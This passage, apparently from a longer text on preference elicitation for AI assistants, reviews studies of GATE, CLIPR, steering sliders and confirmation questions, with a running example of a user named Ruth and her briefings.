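A user who can't write a full description may still be able to answer a specific question. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE. They had GPT-4 question people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the version, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up borderline cases for people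 to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead. GPT-4 then used each person's answers or paragraph to predict their judgments of new cases.

The study had 388 participants. Asking people questions worked better than having them write their own paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. Yes-or-no questions worked better than the paragraphs in every subject, though the difference was not always statistically significant. People generally found answering questions no more tiring than writing, and often less tiring.

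In the email task, predictions based on people's paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information about the person. This may have been chance, but some participants had written rules they didn't follow. One wrote that addresses should end in .com or .co.uk and later accepted one ending in .edu. Asking about a borderline case would have revealed the exception immediately. Likewise, if Ruth asks for "shorter, please", her assistant could ask whether to leave out the price figures.

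GATE keeps the user's answers in a transcript and rereads it for each decision. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes CLIPR, which turns a short dialogue into a numbered list of rules. It begins with sample situations, such as a request for a drink when the kitchen has iced tea, water and coffee. A language model finds a difference between the options that the user hasn't mentioned, such as temperature, and asks about it. When the model determines that it has enough information, it writes rules like "Always serve drinks cold."

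CLIPR then tracks how often the user accepts its decisions. If the acceptance rate drops unusually far below its average, CLIPR may ask another question and propose a revised rule. It adopts the revision only if the new rules would have done at least as well as the current ones on the decisions the user has already judged. This check protects users from their own bad answers. When a simulated user deliberately contradicted its real preferences, CLIPR adopted only 8 of the 33 revisions that followed.

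Hyk and Saisubramanian compared CLIPR with GATE and CIPHER in a study of 30 people, using choices in a kitchen and in some less familiar situations.

| Situations | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 like those used for the questions | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| 41 of new kinds | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

CLIPR's lead over GATE was large only in the familiar situations and averaged about five points across all 55. Each situation had one action labelled correct, and the preference profile was the same for all three methods. The scores may therefore measure how well a method passes on a given set of preferences more than how well it finds out a person's own.

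CLIPR also assumes that preferences are stable, and its safeguard could work against a user whose preferences have changed. Ruth, for example, might have judged 100 briefings under the current rules, 90 before she tired of repeated background and 10 since. A new rule that leaves the background out would fit the last 10 judgments and contradict the other 90, so CLIPR would reject it. Checking revisions only against recent judgments would avoid this but would protect less well against a careless answer.

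### Sliders and settings learned from conversation

A slider asks for even less than a question does. Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, built one on activation steering, a technique that changes a model's output by adding to its internal numbers while it runs:

$$h_{\text{steered}}=h+d\,v$$

Here $h$ is the model's internal state, $v$ is a direction that the researchers found by contrasting, for example, texts about luxury with texts about saving money, and $d$ sets how far to push $h$ along $v$. Fourteen people used four chatbots for tasks such as choosing a gift or planning a trip to Paris. With SELECT, people set $d$ themselves on a slider from −100 to 100. With CALIBRATE, they chose between pairs of answers two or three times, and the chatbot calculated $d$ from their choices. LEARN adjusted $d$ during the conversation, according to how dissatisfied the person's messages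 sounded and in which direction. The fourth chatbot had no steering, so people could only type what they wanted.

Beforehand, participants had rated their preferences on a ten-point scale, which the researchers stretched to run from −100 to 100.

| | SELECT | CALIBRATE | LEARN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting on the same side as the person's own rating | 86% | 86% | 57% |
| Average distance from that rating | 28 | 41 | 50 |
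| People who liked this version best | 6 | 3 | 5 |

After two or three choices, CALIBRATE was on the right side as often as the slider was. LEARN did little better than chance. SELECT's smaller error is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because participants rated themselves twice on much the same scale, and anyone who misjudged their own taste would have made the same mistake both times. With 14 participants, each person also accounts for about seven percentage points.

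Participants' reasons in the interviews explain why no version won outright. One participant doubted that a person and an AI would understand a word on a slider the same way, and thought CALIBRATE avoided this problem by asking questions. Another compared CALIBRATE to an eye test, in which the optician keeps asking which of two lenses is better. People who liked LEARN found it more natural, but several wanted to correct what it had inferred. Many participants also changed their minds during the task, so their initial ratings were no longer an ideal standard for judging any of the three versions.

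All of these versions depended on the researchers picking the right feature. A slider for length would let Ruth adjust her briefings every morning, but it wouldn't remove the repetition.

### Asking the user to confirm a description

An agent can combine these methods by watching for signs that a user's preferences have changed, putting its best guess into words and asking her whether it is right. She doesn't have to notice the change unprompted or find the words for it, and she can still read and edit what the agent wrote.

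Ellis and Huang found that an AI could write better instructions from people's choices than the people wrote themselves, and Reilly and Doherty's participants could pick out their own attribute weights from a set. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a model predicts the user's next request for changes and offers it as a suggestion. Some requests proved inherently hard to predict, so a second model decides when suggestions are good enough to show. The paper didn't test whether users found the suggestions helpful.

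People may agree to a description that is plausible but false. In CLIPR's study, 29 of the 30 participants agreed that the rules it had learned represented their preferences accurately. That is encouraging, but they rated only the rules CLIPR had written for them, so we don't know whether they would have rejected wrong ones. Choice blindness gives reason to doubt that they would, and so do the PRISM participants who endorsed their old statements and then edited them.

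How much a "yes" is worth depends mostly on how often people say it to false descriptions. Suppose the assistant is 60% sure that Ruth is tired of repeated background. Suppose also that people accept 95% of true descriptions and 70% of false ones (all three figures are invented). After she says yes, the probability that the description is true is

$$\frac{0.60\times0.95}{0.60\times0.95+0.40\times0.70}\approx 67\%$$

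Her agreement has added only seven points. If people accepted just 20% of false descriptions, it would have added 28.

After her "yes", the assistant could offer her a choice between two briefings of the same length, one that omits the repeated background and one that keeps it but drops something else. Suppose she is 7.4 times as likely to pick the first if the description is true as she is if it is false. Picking it would then raise the probability that the description is true from 67% to 94%. This assumes that saying "yes" didn't influence her choice, which is doubtful if the assistant asks for both in the same minute. Waiting a few days before offering the choice would help, as would leaving the briefings unlabelled.

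The wording of a question can also lead Ruth to accept the wrong explanation, as in "You seem tired of long briefings. Shall I shorten them?" The assistant would do better to offer competing descriptions, one about length and one about repetition, along with "neither" and "I'm not sure". It could also show her the paragraphs she skipped, so that she has more to judge than the assistant's wording. The assistant would still influence what she comes to want, because it decides which descriptions she sees.

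### Where words do better

Although people are bad at describing their preferences, an agent shouldn't rely on choices and edits alone, because describing a preference is much faster when a person can do it. Suppose a briefing has ten features and Ruth could want more or less of each, which makes 1,024 combinations. If each choice gives her assistant 0.47 bits of information, she would have to choose between at least 21 well-designed pairs, on average, for it to identify the right combination. She can say "Leave out background I've already read" in five seconds, and that covers a feature that may not have been among the ten.

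Words can also express a wish that a person's behaviour contradicts. Someone who is trying to stop buying clothes late at night may go on doing it for months. A system that learns from choices will learn from each purchase to show her more clothes at midnight, and she can correct it only by saying that she doesn't want this. Her words may be the right guide for the agent even if they describe her behaviour badly. She can also rule out something before it happens, such as a connection of under an hour between flights, whereas a system that learns from her choices may have to book a bad connection first.

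Flanigan and Si's paper is mostly about the limits of comparisons, but it also proposes asking people directly for their priorities, through text and other structured questions, and using the answers to interpret their choices. If Ruth says she cares about repetition, her assistant can consider Monday's briefing when interpreting her choice on Tuesday.

A written preference also gives the user control, since she can limit it to her morning briefing or delete it. She may also be able to use it with a different language model, since in Hyk and Saisubramanian's tests many rules that one model wrote worked about as well for another.

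Even a vague complaint is useful if the agent follows it up. When Ruth says "Something about these is getting on my nerves", she doesn't identify which feature bothers her or how it should change, so a system that only stores instructions could do nothing with the complaint. But it distinguishes her from satisfied users whose logs look just like hers, and it gives her assistant a reason to start offering her pairs to choose between.
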